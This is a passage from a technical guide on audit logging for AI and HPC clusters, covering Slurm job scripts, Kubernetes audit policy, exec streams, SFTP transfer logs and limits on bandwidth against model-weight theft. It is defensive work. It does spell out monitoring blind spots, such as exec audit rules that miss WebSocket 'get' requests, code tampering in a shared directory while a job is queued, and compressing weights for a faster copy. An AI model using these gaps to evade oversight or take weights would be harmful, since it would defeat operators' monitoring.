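Storing scripts once also made them harder to delete. In the original design, each script was part of its job's record and was deleted with it. By 2023, according to Edmon, removing an old job deleted the pointer to its script but left the script in the database. Senator (2023) reported in *PurgeJobEnvAfter PurgeJobScriptAfter needed* that Los Alamos National Laboratory wanted to keep job records indefinitely but needed scripts for only two to eight weeks, and that its staff had resorted to editing the database directly.

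Slurm 26.05, which Garey (2026) announced for SchedMD on 26 May 2026, lets a site delete job scripts and environments on their own schedules with the settings PurgeJobScriptAfter and PurgeJobEnvAfter. If a site leaves these unset, Slurm deletes scripts and environments along with the job records, or keeps everything if the site has set no limit for those records either. Nielsen (2026), in *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05*, noticed that the release notes didn't mention the new settings. Nielsen, who helps run a cluster at the Technical University of Denmark, recommends starting at 2,000 days and lowering the figure gradually so that a large first deletion doesn't overload the database.

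Deletion is permanent unless the site turns on archiving, which writes the old data to files first. These files are saved in /tmp by default, which many Linux systems clear automatically, so an administrator who wants to keep the archive should choose another location. The support staff's two to eight weeks may be too short for security staff, who sometimes learn of a theft months later.

### Logging every request with a job_submit plugin

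The controller runs job_submit plugins on every job request, whether it came from sbatch, srun, salloc or the REST interface, so they are the best single place to log submissions. SchedMD's *Job Submit Plugin API* describes a ready-made plugin that logs selected settings and another that runs a site's own Lua script. For batch jobs, the Lua script can read the text of the job script and individual environment variables.

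The plugin runs before the controller checks whether the user may have the requested resources, so it can log requests that Slurm later rejects, such as repeated attempts to use a restricted group of nodes. The controller also calls a related function whenever someone changes an existing job. A site should log those calls too, or its log will show only the job's original settings after someone changes its start time or account.

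The plugin has some important limits:

- Only sbatch sends the user's environment to the controller; srun and salloc do not.
- The request contains only the values that the user set, because Slurm fills in its defaults later.
- The controller holds internal locks while the Lua script runs, and it runs only one copy at a time. Most of its other work has to wait.

The locks matter most on a busy cluster. With 50,000 jobs a day, a script that took a tenth of a second per job would hold up the controller for a total of 83 minutes, compared with 50 seconds if it took a thousandth of a second. The script should therefore write a short line to a local log and leave slower work, such as copying files or contacting another server, to a different program.

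An administrator should also submit a test job after every change to the Lua script. If the new version is broken, a running controller keeps using the last version that worked, so jobs go through as usual but the new logging never starts.

Sites that need only the origin of each request can turn on the AuditRPCs setting. The controller then logs the network address, user and type of every request it receives, according to SchedMD's *slurm.conf*. The address can show whether a job was submitted from a login node or by another job on a compute node. Cloud customers may have to rely on the logs their provider offers. AWS (2026) added scheduler audit, REST interface and accounting service logs to its managed Slurm service in April.

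#### Filters in the user's own commands

Slurm can also run cli_filter plugins inside sbatch, srun and salloc before they contact the controller. One of these plugins writes all of a submission's options and its environment variables to the system log. It covers srun and salloc, whose environments never reach the controller, and its checks don't slow the controller down.

Jacobsen, who presented the idea at NERSC, warned that a site can't rely on these filters for security. They run in a program that the user starts, with the user's permissions, so the site doesn't fully control them. Requests through the REST interface don't pass through them. Another cli_filter plugin that runs later can also change the options, making the log differ from what the controller received.

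The filters are still useful for support and extra detail, as long as the site treats the controller's log as authoritative. A job that appears in the controller's log but has no filter entry was submitted another way, often through a web portal or an approved tool. A site that knows which tools it runs can quickly find the exceptions.

### What a stored script leaves out

A job script is often only a few lines long because its main purpose is to start other programs. Here is a plausible version of train.sh:

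```
#!/bin/bash
#SBATCH --nodes=4
#SBATCH --gpus-per-node=8
module load cuda
srun apptainer exec train.sif python train.py --config "$1"
```

The database would store all five lines. They establish that the job asked for 32 GPUs and ran a Python program inside a container, which is a packaged set of software that runs in partial isolation from the rest of the machine. They leave out nearly everything that determined what the job did:

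- The "module load" line selects the site's current default version of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on GPUs. An administrator may change that default next week.
- The file train.sif contains the operating system files and libraries inside the container. Someone can replace it with another file of the same name.
- The program train.py contains the training code, and it probably loads dozens of other files.
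- The "$1" stands for a configuration file that the user named when submitting the job. The submit line contains its name but not its contents.

Slurm copies none of these files. The sbatch manual from SchedMD states that the batch script is the only user file that Slurm moves.

Slurm copies the batch script, train.sh, at submission, so editing that file afterwards has no effect on the waiting job. But the job reads the program, train.py, when it runs, which may be two days later. If a user fixes a bug in both files while the job is queued, the job will run the old script with the new program.

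The same delay gives someone else an opportunity to tamper with the job. Research groups often keep their training code in a shared directory. Suppose a member of the group adds a line to train.py that slightly corrupts the model's training data, waits for a colleague's job to start, and then removes the line. The stored script, submit line and environment would be as the colleague intended, and Slurm would list the colleague as the job's owner because it ran under their account. To find the change, an investigator would need to know what train.py contained when the job started.

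### Recording the code that ran

Sites can preserve this information by recording a commit hash, recording a container digest, or copying the files when the job starts.

Git, the most widely used version-control system, gives each saved version of a project a commit hash of about 40 characters that identifies the exact contents of every file. But researchers often run code with edits they haven't yet saved as a new version, and the hash then identifies the version before those edits. A site should therefore record the unsaved differences too, which are usually short. The hash is also useful only while somebody keeps the project's history, so the site needs a copy of the repository that individual users can't rewrite.

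A container digest is a hash of the container's contents. It identifies a container much more reliably than a name such as "train:latest", which can refer to a different container every day. However, clusters commonly give containers access to the user's home directory and shared storage. If train.py is in either place, the digest doesn't cover it.

Copying the files preserves the code, including edits that nobody committed to Git. Some sites began copying job scripts this way before Slurm could store them. In the discussion of Edmon's request, Kilian Cavalotti of Stanford described a program that ran on the controller at the start of each job and saved the script and a full description of the job. The same method could copy a project's code directory but would take far more space. At 5 MB per job, 50,000 jobs a day would produce 250 GB of copies daily before deduplication.

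| Method | What it identifies or preserves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Commit hash | Every file in a saved version of the project | Unsaved edits; software installed elsewhere |
| Container digest | All the software inside the container | Files that the container reads from outside |
| Copy at job start | The copied files, including unsaved edits | Files outside the copied directories; later changes |

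The site also has to decide which program makes the record. The simplest choice is a line in the job script that prints the commit hash. This suits honest users who want to reproduce their own results, but users can edit their scripts and output files. A program that the site runs before each job is harder to tamper with, but it can't easily determine which files the script will use. Kernel logs from the compute node can later provide the names of the files that were opened, but not their contents.

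For the most sensitive jobs, a site can avoid this problem by making a read-only copy of the code at submission and running the job from that copy. Nobody in the research group can then change the code while the job is waiting, and the copy preserves the files the job used. Users can no longer make a quick fix to a queued job and have to resubmit it, which on a busy cluster could mean another day in the queue. That would irritate most researchers if it applied to every small test, but it is easier to justify for long training runs and for any job that can read the weights of a valuable model.

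## Kubernetes jobs and commands run in containers

Kubernetes can run the same training program as Slurm, but it has no accounting database for finished jobs. The nearest equivalent is the API audit log, which records who asked the cluster's control interface to do what. An administrator has to turn this log on and choose how much detail to store.

### From the user's request to the running container

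Kubernetes runs programs in pods, which are groups of one or more containers that run together on the same machine. A Job is an instruction to run pods until a task is finished. Users and the cluster's own components send such instructions to the API server, the program that provides the control interface. Most people reach it with a command-line tool called kubectl.

Kubernetes' *Jobs*, a page of the project's documentation, has an example Job called distributed-training that runs eight pods with one GPU each. Suppose a user called Alice submits it by typing "kubectl apply -f job.yaml". A recording of her terminal contains that command and the reply "job.batch/distributed-training created". The remaining steps happen elsewhere:

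1. kubectl sends the contents of job.yaml to the API server with Alice's credentials.
2. The API server checks that Alice may create Jobs. It passes the request through admission plugins, which can change or reject it, and stores the Job.
3. The job controller, a background program that watches for new Jobs, asks the API server to create eight pods.
4. The scheduler assigns each pod to a machine.
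5. The kubelet, the Kubernetes service on each machine, starts the containers.
6. If the training program contacts the API server, it uses a service account, which is an account for software.

Alice's name appears only on the request in steps 1 and 2. The job controller makes the requests in step 3 under its own service account or under one account that all the built-in controllers share, depending on a startup option described in Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*. In step 6, a pod that names no service account shares one called "default" with every other such pod in its namespace, the section of the cluster that typically belongs to one team. Anyone with the standard "edit" role can also run pods as any service account in the namespace, so a service account's name is weak evidence of who was responsible.

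Each pod has labels with its Job's name and unique ID, which an investigator can use to trace the pod back to Alice. The ID is safer to rely on because someone can delete a Job and create another with the same name. For scheduled work, the investigator also has to trace the Job to a CronJob, which Alice creates once and a controller uses to create a new Job every night.

### What the API audit log stores

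The API server logs nothing until an administrator gives it a policy file and a destination for the log, according to Kubernetes' *Auditing*. It can create an event at four stages of a request:

- RequestReceived, when the request arrives;
- ResponseStarted, when the API server has sent the headers of its response but not the body, which applies only to long-running requests;
- ResponseComplete, when the response has finished;
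- Panic, when the API server suffers an internal error.

An ordinary request therefore produces two events. Most sites can omit the first, because the second contains the same request along with its result.

The policy is a list of rules, each with one of four levels. The API server compares an event with the rules in order, and the first matching rule sets the level.

| Level | What the log contains about Alice's Job |
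|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Metadata | Alice's user name, the time, the Job's name and the result, but no image, command or environment variables |
| Request | The metadata and the Job as Alice submitted it, including its image, command and environment variables |
| RequestResponse | All of the above and the Job as the API server stored it, including its unique ID |

The last two levels can differ because the API server copies the request before it fills in default values or runs admission plugins, according to Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)*. If a plugin replaced the image in Alice's Job, the Request level would record only the image she asked for.

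A web portal may use its own credentials to submit Jobs on behalf of a named user, which Kubernetes calls impersonation. The audit event then contains both names. An investigator shouldn't trust the software name in the event, because the client supplies it. The client can also forge every source address in the list except the last.

Even a complete Job specification may contain little information about the program it runs. The example Job uses the image "training-image:latest" and has no command, so it runs whatever the image starts by default. A site can require a digest instead of that name, for the same reason as with Slurm containers.

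### A policy that stores Jobs but not secrets

This short policy stores the full specification of each Job and pod:

```
apiVersion: audit.k8s.io/v1
kind: Policy
omitStages: ["RequestReceived"]
omitManagedFields: true
rules:
- level: RequestResponse
  verbs: ["create", "update", "patch", "delete"]
  resources:
  - group: "batch"
    resources: ["jobs", "cronjobs"]
  - group: ""
    resources: ["pods", "pods/ephemeralcontainers"]
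- level: Metadata
```

The first rule applies when someone creates, changes or deletes a Job or pod. It doesn't apply to reads, because recording them would fill the log with copies of pod lists. The rule covers pods as well as Jobs because admission plugins can change a pod after the API server has stored the Job, and because users can create pods directly. The "ephemeralcontainers" entry covers kubectl debug, which can add a temporary container to a running pod.

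The second rule logs everything else as metadata, including requests for Secrets, the objects in which Kubernetes stores passwords and keys. If someone reads a Secret, the log records the person's user name and the Secret's name but not its value. If Alice's Job takes a password from a Secret, the Job's specification contains only a reference to the Secret.

However, if Alice types the password directly into the Job as an environment variable, the log contains it. A site should tell users to refer to Secrets instead and restrict who can read the log. An administrator who later adds a broader rule that stores request bodies should place a Metadata rule for Secrets above it, as in the sample policy in Kubernetes' documentation.

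The policy may also store too little in two situations. Teams sometimes keep a training script in a ConfigMap, an object for configuration text, and the policy logs changes to ConfigMaps without their contents. If a team keeps passwords out of its ConfigMaps, the site can add a rule that logs the contents of ConfigMaps in that team's namespace. Many AI teams submit work through higher-level objects such as JobSet, whose controller creates the Jobs. Alice's name is then on the request for the JobSet rather than the requests for the Jobs, so the site should add JobSets to the first rule.

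Audit events can be lost before they are stored. When the API server writes to a local file, it normally finishes writing each event before it responds to the client. When it sends events to another machine, it holds up to 10,000 of them in memory by default and drops any that don't fit. At 100 events a second, that buffer would fill in less than two minutes during an outage at the receiving end. The API server counts dropped events in the metric apiserver_audit_error_total, which is worth setting an alert on.

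A stricter setting makes a request fail if the API server can't log its arrival. This setting needs the RequestReceived stage, so a site that uses it should remove the omitStages line from the policy above.

### exec, attach, cp and port-forward

Four kubectl commands connect a user to a running pod. The exec command starts a program, often a shell, in a container, while attach connects to the program already running there. The cp command copies files, and port-forward carries network connections to the pod, much as SSH port forwarding does to a server.

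Each streaming connection begins with one ordinary request to the API server. The client and server then convert the HTTP connection into a two-way stream (Kubernetes, 2024). All later input and output travels through that stream without further API requests, so the audit log contains the opening request but nothing the user types or copies afterwards.

The request that opens an exec session includes the command in its URL. *Kubernetes Pod Exec with Curl or Wget to HTTPS*, a detection rule from the security monitoring vendor Elastic, reconstructs the command from this URL and raises an alert if it downloads something from the web. Even the Metadata level stores the URL, along with any password the user included in the command. If the command is just "bash", the log records only that word, even if the user works in the shell for hours.

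| Command | What the API audit log contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| kubectl exec | User, pod and the command that started | Later input and all output |
| kubectl attach | User and pod | All input and output |
| kubectl cp | User, pod and an exec request for the tar program, with a path inside the container | File contents, sizes and the path on the user's machine |
| kubectl port-forward | User and pod | Port, number of connections and data |

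The log entry for `kubectl cp` looks like one for `kubectl exec` because `cp` uses `exec` to run tar, which packs and unpacks files. The sample port-forward request in *KEP-4006*, the design document for Kubernetes' current streaming method, has no port number. One request can carry any number of connections, so a single log entry could represent loading one web page or downloading files all night.

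The log can at least show how long a connection lasted. The API server creates the ResponseComplete event only when it has no more data to send, which for these commands should be when the stream closes. An alert triggered by this event would therefore arrive after the user has left the shell. A site can get an earlier warning by alerting on ResponseStarted instead.

### How WebSockets changed the request type

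Until recently, kubectl opened these streams with SPDY, a protocol that many network proxies no longer support. According to Kubernetes, it has used WebSockets by default since version 1.30 for exec, attach and cp, and since 1.31 for port-forward. With SPDY, kubectl opened the connection with a POST request, but the WebSocket standard requires GET, so the verb for the same action in the audit log changes from "create" to "get".

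A detection rule that matches only "create" will miss exec requests from current versions of kubectl and will produce no error. Elastic's *Kubernetes User Exec into Pod* (2022) now matches both "create" and "get", but an older version matched only "create". Anyone who copied the rule into their own monitoring system should check which version they have.

The audit policy can have the same problem. To save space, a site might put a rule near the top that discards all "get" requests as harmless reads. That rule would also discard the record of every shell that someone opened in a container over WebSockets.

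The change also let some users with read-only roles run exec, because their roles allowed "get". Since version 1.35, the API server by default also checks for permission to "create" before it opens a WebSocket stream. This check is separate, so the verb in the audit event presumably remains "get".

Both verbs will remain in use for some time. Kubernetes 1.38, planned for 16 December 2026, will stop administrators from turning WebSockets off, but kubectl will still fall back to SPDY if a server rejects WebSockets. The simplest solution is to match the subresource ("exec", "attach" or "portforward") and ignore the verb.

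### What a recording proxy adds

A recording proxy between kubectl and the API server can store the stream that the audit log lacks. Teleport records all the terminal output of kubectl exec, which makes it useful for interactive shells. These recordings have the same gaps as Teleport's SSH recordings, but the audit log contains the text of any single command run without a terminal.

Tailscale also built a recorder for Kubernetes. It stores the command and its output for exec, attach, debug and run, but not what the user types. Tailscale no longer offers it to new customers and plans to end support in August 2027, so it isn't a sensible choice for a new cluster.

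A proxy records much less about a Job. The submission passes through it, but the sample event for an ordinary request in Teleport's *Kubernetes Clusters Audit Events* has only the user, the address of the object, the verb and the result. If Teleport logs a new Job the same way, the event won't include the image or command. The pods then run on compute nodes, and their output doesn't pass through the proxy unless someone requests it.

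A proxy also misses anyone who connects to the API server by another route. If every user is supposed to go through the proxy, the last source address in each exec event should belong to it or to a known load balancer. Any other address points to a session that the proxy didn't record.

### Output that disappears with the pod

Whatever a container prints goes to a log on the machine where it runs, and users read it with "kubectl logs". Kubernetes removes this text along with the pod, which can happen in several ways:

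- A user deletes the Job, and Kubernetes deletes its pods.
- Someone suspends the Job, which deletes the pods that are still running.
- The Job has a time limit for cleanup, a feature that Kubernetes' *Automatic Cleanup for Finished Jobs* describes, and a controller deletes it when that time has passed.
- The Job fails too often. With one of the two restart settings, Kubernetes then terminates the pod, and Kubernetes warns that the output may be lost.

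To keep the output, a site needs a collector on each machine to copy it to separate storage as the program prints it. The collector should save the pod's name and the Job's unique ID with each line, because the output of one training run may be spread over several pods. By default, a Job can retry a failed pod up to six times, and the first failure is often the most informative.

Deleting a Job also removes its specification from the cluster, so the audit log may then contain the only copy. A site should therefore keep its audit log for at least as long as its terminal recordings.

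### Jobs submitted through Ray

Some software accepts jobs through its own interface and runs them in pods that already exist. Ray, a system for spreading Python programs over many machines, is a common example in AI work. A team typically starts a Ray cluster once, as a set of long-running pods, and then sends jobs to Ray over HTTP. Ray starts each job as a process inside those pods, so the Kubernetes API server receives no request for it. The audit log might show Alice creating the Ray pods in March but none of the hundreds of jobs her team has run in them since.

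Users often reach Ray's interface through kubectl port-forward. In that case the log also records who opened a connection to the Ray pod, but not which jobs they submitted through it.

Ray keeps its own list of jobs, with each job's status and the command that started it. A site should copy this list and Ray's log files to separate storage, because they can disappear with the pod that runs Ray's central service. The records may also lack user names, since older versions of Ray accept jobs without a login. Attackers have run their own programs on other organisations' machines through Ray job interfaces exposed to the internet.

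A proxy that requires a login can protect the interface and log who submitted each job. Alternatively, a site can have users submit a RayJob, an object that Ray's Kubernetes add-on provides. The submission then passes through the Kubernetes API server, so the audit log can record it if the site adds RayJobs to the first rule of its audit policy. The compute nodes' kernel logs also record programs that start inside Ray's pods, but matching those programs to people takes further work.

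### Slurm on Kubernetes

Some clusters run Slurm itself inside Kubernetes. CoreWeave, a GPU cloud company, offers such a system, called SUNK. Usually, the Slurm controller and each compute node run in separate, long-running pods. When Alice types "sbatch train.sh", Slurm starts her script in a pod that already exists, so her job is recorded in Slurm's database but not in the Kubernetes audit log, which shows only the pod's earlier creation.

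If an administrator uses kubectl exec to open a shell in one of those pods, the command appears in the audit log but not in the scheduler's records, because it doesn't go through Slurm. Suppose Alice's job ran from 02:00 to 09:00 and produced a corrupted model. Slurm's records would identify the pod that ran it, and the audit log could show that someone opened a shell in that pod at 03:12.

On SUNK, an administrator installs Slurm's job_submit script, which can log every submission, by putting its text in a Kubernetes ConfigMap. Anyone who can edit that ConfigMap may be able to turn the logging off. The policy above would record who edited it and when, but not the new text, so a site that runs Slurm this way should add a rule that stores the full contents of ConfigMaps in Slurm's namespace.

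CoreWeave also warns that an invalid script crashes Slurm's controller, presumably when the controller restarts and has no earlier version to fall back on.

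## File transfers with scp, sftp and rsync

A user who types "scp dtn1:model.safetensors ." on a laptop downloads a file from dtn1, one of the cluster's data transfer nodes, without opening a shell there. A session recorder may store the whole file or nothing, depending on its design. The SSH server's logs are usually a better record of the transfer. OpenSSH can log the path of each file and the number of bytes it read or wrote, but an administrator has to turn this on, and it works only for transfers that use the SFTP protocol.

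### The protocol behind each tool

SFTP, the SSH File Transfer Protocol, consists of requests such as open, read, write, rename and remove. The sftp client sends a subsystem request, and the SSH server starts the sftp-server program or uses its built-in version, internal-sftp. The client must name each file it opens, so the server can log the name.

The older scp protocol gives the server less to log. The client sends an exec request that starts a second copy of scp on the server, and the two copies pass the file through the channel. Because sftp-server never runs, it logs nothing about the transfer. Since OpenSSH 9.0, released in April 2022, scp has used SFTP by default (Miller, 2022).

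The -O option makes scp use the older protocol. The manual text in *scp* (Maste, 2022) lists ordinary reasons to do this, such as a server without SFTP or an unusual wildcard in a file name, so occasional use isn't suspicious by itself.

The client chooses the protocol, so upgrading only the cluster won't move every scp transfer to SFTP. A laptop with OpenSSH 8.9 will normally use the older SCP protocol even if the server is new. Red Hat made SFTP the default for scp in RHEL 9, where an administrator can disable the older protocol by creating /etc/ssh/disable_scp. Users with old clients will then get errors, but the scp transfers that still work will appear in the SFTP log.

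The third tool, rsync, compares the files at both ends and normally sends only the parts that differ. According to the rsync documentation, when it runs over SSH, the client uses the remote shell to start an rsync server process on the other machine. The SSH client sends an exec request for a command that begins with "rsync --server" and includes "--sender" if the cluster is sending the files. The kernel's audit log can capture this command, usually with the path the user asked for. If that path is a directory, the log won't list the files inside it.

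A site can also run rsync as a daemon, a long-running service with its own configuration file. The daemon restricts clients to areas called modules, according to *rsync architecture*, a message on the rsync mailing list. It can log each file it transfers. If a client connects through the daemon's own network port, the SSH server has no record of the transfer.

| Transfer | What the SSH server starts | What the cluster can log |
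|---|---|---|
| sftp | SFTP server | Path and byte counts for each file |
| scp, version 9.0 or newer | SFTP server | Path and byte counts for each file |
| scp, older version or with -O | A second copy of scp | The command and its path, in the kernel's audit log |
| rsync over SSH | An rsync server process | The command and usually its path, in the kernel's audit log |
| rsync daemon on its own port | Nothing | Each file, in the daemon's log |

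### Reading the sftp-server log

By default, sftp-server logs only errors, according to OpenSSH's *sftp-server(8)*. Red Hat's *Logging sftp commands* turns on more detail by adding an option to one line of the SSH server's configuration:

```
Subsystem sftp /usr/libexec/openssh/sftp-server -l VERBOSE
```

The INFO level is enough for most sites. It logs when files are opened, closed, renamed or deleted, according to the source code, *sftp-server.c* (Friedl, 2024). VERBOSE adds lookups of file properties and the reason for each refused request.

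Suppose Alice downloads one 5 GB file of model weights. At the INFO level, the log would contain lines like these:

```
02:14:07 dtn1 sftp-server[4711]: session opened for local user alice from [192.0.2.10]
02:14:09 dtn1 sftp-server[4711]: open "/proj/llm/model-01.safetensors" flags READ mode 0666
02:14:59 dtn1 sftp-server[4711]: close "/proj/llm/model-01.safetensors" bytes read 5000000000 written 0
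02:15:02 dtn1 sftp-server[4711]: session closed for local user alice from [192.0.2.10]
```

The third line is the most useful. "Read" and "written" describe what the server did, so a download appears as bytes read and an upload as bytes written. The server had the file open for 50 seconds, which gives an average speed of 100 MB/s. The line doesn't contain Alice's name, so an investigator has to use the process number, 4711, to find the session line that does. Linux reuses process numbers, so the investigator also has to match the machine and time. The "mode 0666" is a server default unrelated to the file's actual permissions.

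Several details in the source code affect how an investigator should read these lines:

- The server writes the "open" line before it tries to open the file. If the attempt fails, a line such as "sent status Permission denied" follows and there is no "close" line.
- A line that begins with "forced close" means that the session ended while the file was still open, perhaps because the connection broke. Its byte counts cover the part that the server had handled by then.
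- The counts are totals since the file was opened, so they can be smaller or larger than the file. SSH, a company whose own server writes a similar line, warns that one client can open the same file several times and produce a separate line each time.
- The path is the one the client asked for. If it was a symbolic link, the log contains the link's name and not the name of the file it points to.

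The "bytes read" count can also include data that never left the machine. Since OpenSSH 9.0, an SFTP client can ask the server to copy a file to another place on the same machine. Such a copy raises the original file's "bytes read" count as a download would, but the new file's "close" line shows a matching number of bytes written.

The log is complete only for accounts restricted to SFTP. A user with a shell can move files in many other ways, and sftp-server can't log any of them.

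### Restricted directories and log facilities

Sites often confine outside collaborators to a single directory with a Linux feature called chroot, which makes that directory look like the top of the file system. Paths in the log then start from that directory, so if Alice's is /chroots/alice, the log entry "/results.tar" refers to /chroots/alice/results.tar.

The restriction can also stop the logging. Programs normally send log messages through a socket at /dev/log, which a confined program can't reach. Red Hat describes two solutions for RHEL 6 and 7:

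- The SSH server's privileged process can pass the messages on. This needs no setup for each user, but the messages appear under the name sshd in the general security log.
- An administrator can create a logging socket inside each user's directory. The messages can then go to a separate file, but the site may need extra SELinux rules, which control what each program may access.

The first method also ignores the log facility, a label that the logging service uses to sort messages into files. If an administrator chose the facility LOCAL3 for SFTP and sent it to /var/log/sftp.log, that file would stay empty while the entries went to /var/log/secure. Anyone who checked only sftp.log would conclude that nobody had transferred anything. Red Hat's *'internal-sftp' subsystem from SSH daemon does not use the specified log-facility* describes a site where an update broke a working setup in much this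 way, so an administrator should check the log file after updates too.

Confined accounts usually have a forced command, which overrides the Subsystem line and its logging options. The forced command accepts the same options, as Miller explained in *logging details* (2010), and Red Hat recommends repeating them there.

OpenSSH (2026) disclosed in July that internal-sftp before version 10.4 silently dropped every command-line argument after the ninth, so logging options that looked correct may have had no effect. Sites with many options should upgrade or move the logging options to the front.

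### Storing, hashing or inspecting the content

All these logs contain transfer metadata. They can show that Alice downloaded 5 GB from a file called results.tar, but not whether the file held plots or model weights. To find out, a site can store a copy of each transferred file, compute its hash, or inspect it at a gateway on its way out. These methods need very different amounts of resources for a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a training run that contains the model's weights and whatever else the run needs to resume. A large checkpoint can take up 10 TB.

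Storing a copy of each transferred file is the only method that lets an investigator examine the whole file months later. But a team that moved one 10 TB checkpoint a day would add 300 TB of sensitive data a month, so it makes more sense to copy only small files, such as scripts and configuration files.

A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes. Computing one for 10 TB at 1 GB/s, a plausible speed for one processor core, takes 2 hours and 47 minutes. Sixteen cores working on separate files could finish in about 10 minutes if the storage could supply 16 GB/s. A hash can confirm that a file is an exact copy of a known one, but the hash of a compressed version won't match.

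A site can avoid hashing at transfer time by hashing each checkpoint once, when the training run saves it, and making the files read-only. An SFTP log entry with the same path and the full number of bytes is then good evidence of what the user downloaded.

An inspection gateway decrypts each transfer, examines the data and either forwards or holds it. To keep up with a 10 Gbit/s connection, it has to process 1.25 GB every second. It can recognise some files from the beginning alone. For example, a file in Safetensors, a common format for model weights, starts with a readable list of the model's arrays. The gateway can't read an archive that the user has encrypted, but it can hold the archive until someone approves it.

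| Method | Cost for a 10 TB checkpoint | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Store a copy | 10 TB of protected storage for each transfer | Creates more copies of the weights |
| Hash the files | Nearly 3 hours of one core's time | Recognises only exact copies |
| Inspect at a gateway | A machine that can keep up with the network | Can't read encrypted files; attackers may target the gateway |

Holding files for approval is reasonable for a small group of machines that stores valuable model weights and rarely sends out large files, but it would be impractical on a university cluster where hundreds of people move data every day.

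### How long a terabyte takes to transfer

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a 10 Gbit/s connection needs at least 800 seconds to carry it.

| Speed | 1 TB | 10 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 80 seconds | 13 minutes |
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 9 days |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | 93 days |

Real transfers take longer because of protocol overhead and slow disks. However, a thief doesn't need the entire checkpoint. A common training setup stores about 14 bytes per weight, so a model with 700 billion weights has a checkpoint of roughly 10 TB. The weights alone take up 1.4 TB at two bytes each, or 350 GB when compressed to four bits each. The compressed version would usually still work well, and copying it would take less than five minutes at 10 Gbit/s. A site should therefore base its alerts and limits on the smallest useful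 copy.

These times also determine which logs can support an alert. An hourly log check may run long after a fast transfer has finished. The SFTP server logs byte counts only when it closes a file, so the transfer size for a single 1 TB file downloaded at 100 Mbit/s won't appear for 22 hours. The "open" line appears immediately, so it is the better alert trigger for directories that contain weights.

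Network equipment can count bytes while a transfer is still running, but some routers issue a flow record for a long connection only every 30 minutes by default. At 10 Gbit/s, a terabyte could leave the cluster in that time. An administrator can usually shorten the interval to a minute.

Many routers also examine only a sample of the packets, which has little effect on the measurement of large transfers. A terabyte in 1,500-byte packets is about 670 million packets. A router that sampled one in a thousand would still count around 670,000 of them and could estimate the total to within a fraction of a percent.

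An alert should total the bytes sent by each user to each destination over a day or longer, because teams usually split model weights into files of a few gigabytes. The right threshold depends on the normal volume of outbound traffic. An astronomy group may send out several terabytes every night, while on machines that normally send out only log messages and text, even 10 GB in a day would justify a phone call.

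### Limits on outbound data

A site can also limit how fast data leaves. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth from the computing environments that hold the company's model weights. Most of the report's security measures follow established practice elsewhere, but Anthropic considers this one more experimental.

Limiting outbound bandwidth makes copying a large model very slow because the weights are so big, and even a low limit can leave enough room for ordinary traffic. Anthropic says its security systems can also block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. In May 2025, it said it expected to reach, over time, a limit low enough to make undetected theft very difficult. Setting limits had already helped by forcing the company to learn how data was leaving its systems.

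The report gives no figure for the limit and no test results, so it is better evidence for the idea than for its effectiveness. To make transferring 350 GB take at least a week, the site would have to limit total bandwidth to about 4.6 Mbit/s. The limit would have to apply to the whole environment, because a thief could otherwise use several connections at once. That is enough bandwidth for log messages and a fair amount of text but far too little for moving data sets, so the site would need a separate, approved route for those.

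A limit also only slows a copy, which will still finish if nobody reads the alerts for a week. Along with its limits, Anthropic requires a second person to approve each employee's access to weights, and that access expires automatically.

Operators of a general research cluster can't impose such a limit everywhere, because moving large data sets is part of the cluster's purpose. They can still put valuable model weights on a separate group of machines with a low limit, without applying that limit to the ordinary data transfer nodes.

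### Transfers that bypass the SSH server

The SFTP log covers only transfers in which the cluster's machine is the server. If Alice logs in to a login node and types `scp model.safetensors otherhost:`, the login node is the client, and any SFTP log is on the other organisation's machine. The site then has to rely on the terminal recording, the kernel's audit log and flow records.

Copying a file between two remote machines can also hide its real destination. When Alice uses scp on her laptop to copy a file from one cluster to another, the data passes through the laptop by default, so each cluster logs the laptop's address instead of the other cluster's. The -R option makes one remote machine contact the other directly, but OpenSSH began phasing it out in version 10.6 in October 2026 (OpenSSH, 2026).

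#### Uploads from inside a job

A batch job can upload files with curl, a cloud provider's command-line tool or a Python library. The connection starts on a compute node, so neither the login node nor the SSH server records it. The stored job script may contain the upload command. The kernel's audit log can capture curl and its arguments, but a Python library can upload a file from within a program that is already running, without starting a new process.

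Many clusters send outbound traffic from compute nodes through a shared gateway that replaces each node's address with its own. Flow records collected outside the gateway show every upload as coming from the gateway. To trace uploads to a node, a site should collect flow records inside the gateway or keep the gateway's record of which node used which connection. If the nodes can reach the internet only through a web proxy, the proxy can log the destination's name and the number of bytes, even when the content is encrypted.

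#### Globus

Many research sites use Globus, a file transfer service from the University of Chicago that does not use SSH. Alice picks a source and a destination on a web page, and Globus starts the transfer on the servers at both ends. The data travels directly between the two sites, and the transfer continues after she closes her browser.

Globus records can be more informative than SFTP logs. Globus records the user, source and destination of each transfer task. It identifies the destination by its collection name, which is usually easier to interpret than a network address. The site's own transfer server can log the path and size of each file. A site should save both the task records and the server logs, because the task records show where the data went and the server logs remain under the site's control. Browser downloads, if the site allows them, don't create transfer tasks and appear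 only in the server logs.

#### Object storage

Object stores such as Amazon S3 hold files as objects, which programs read and write through web requests. Their access logs can include the requester, the object, the client's address and the number of bytes sent. Administrators usually have to turn these logs on, and Amazon doesn't guarantee that its server access logs are complete or arrive promptly.

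Large downloads are often split into many requests for parts of one object, which an investigator has to add up. A temporary download link carries the permissions of the user who created it, and the download typically appears in the log under that user's name even if someone else downloaded the file.

These logs help only if the site controls the store. If a job uploads weights to someone else's storage account, that account's owner holds the access log, and the site can use only its own program logs and flow records.

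### File-system audit logs

The file system can log access to weights whichever program opens them. Lustre, a file system common on large clusters, can keep a changelog of file operations that includes the user and the node. An administrator has to turn the changelog on and configure it to include file opens, because by default it records mainly changes. Compute nodes read file data from separate storage servers, so the changelog doesn't contain byte counts. Lustre can also count the bytes that each job reads and writes, but it discards these totals soon after the job stops reading and writing, so a site that wants them has to collect them every few minutes.

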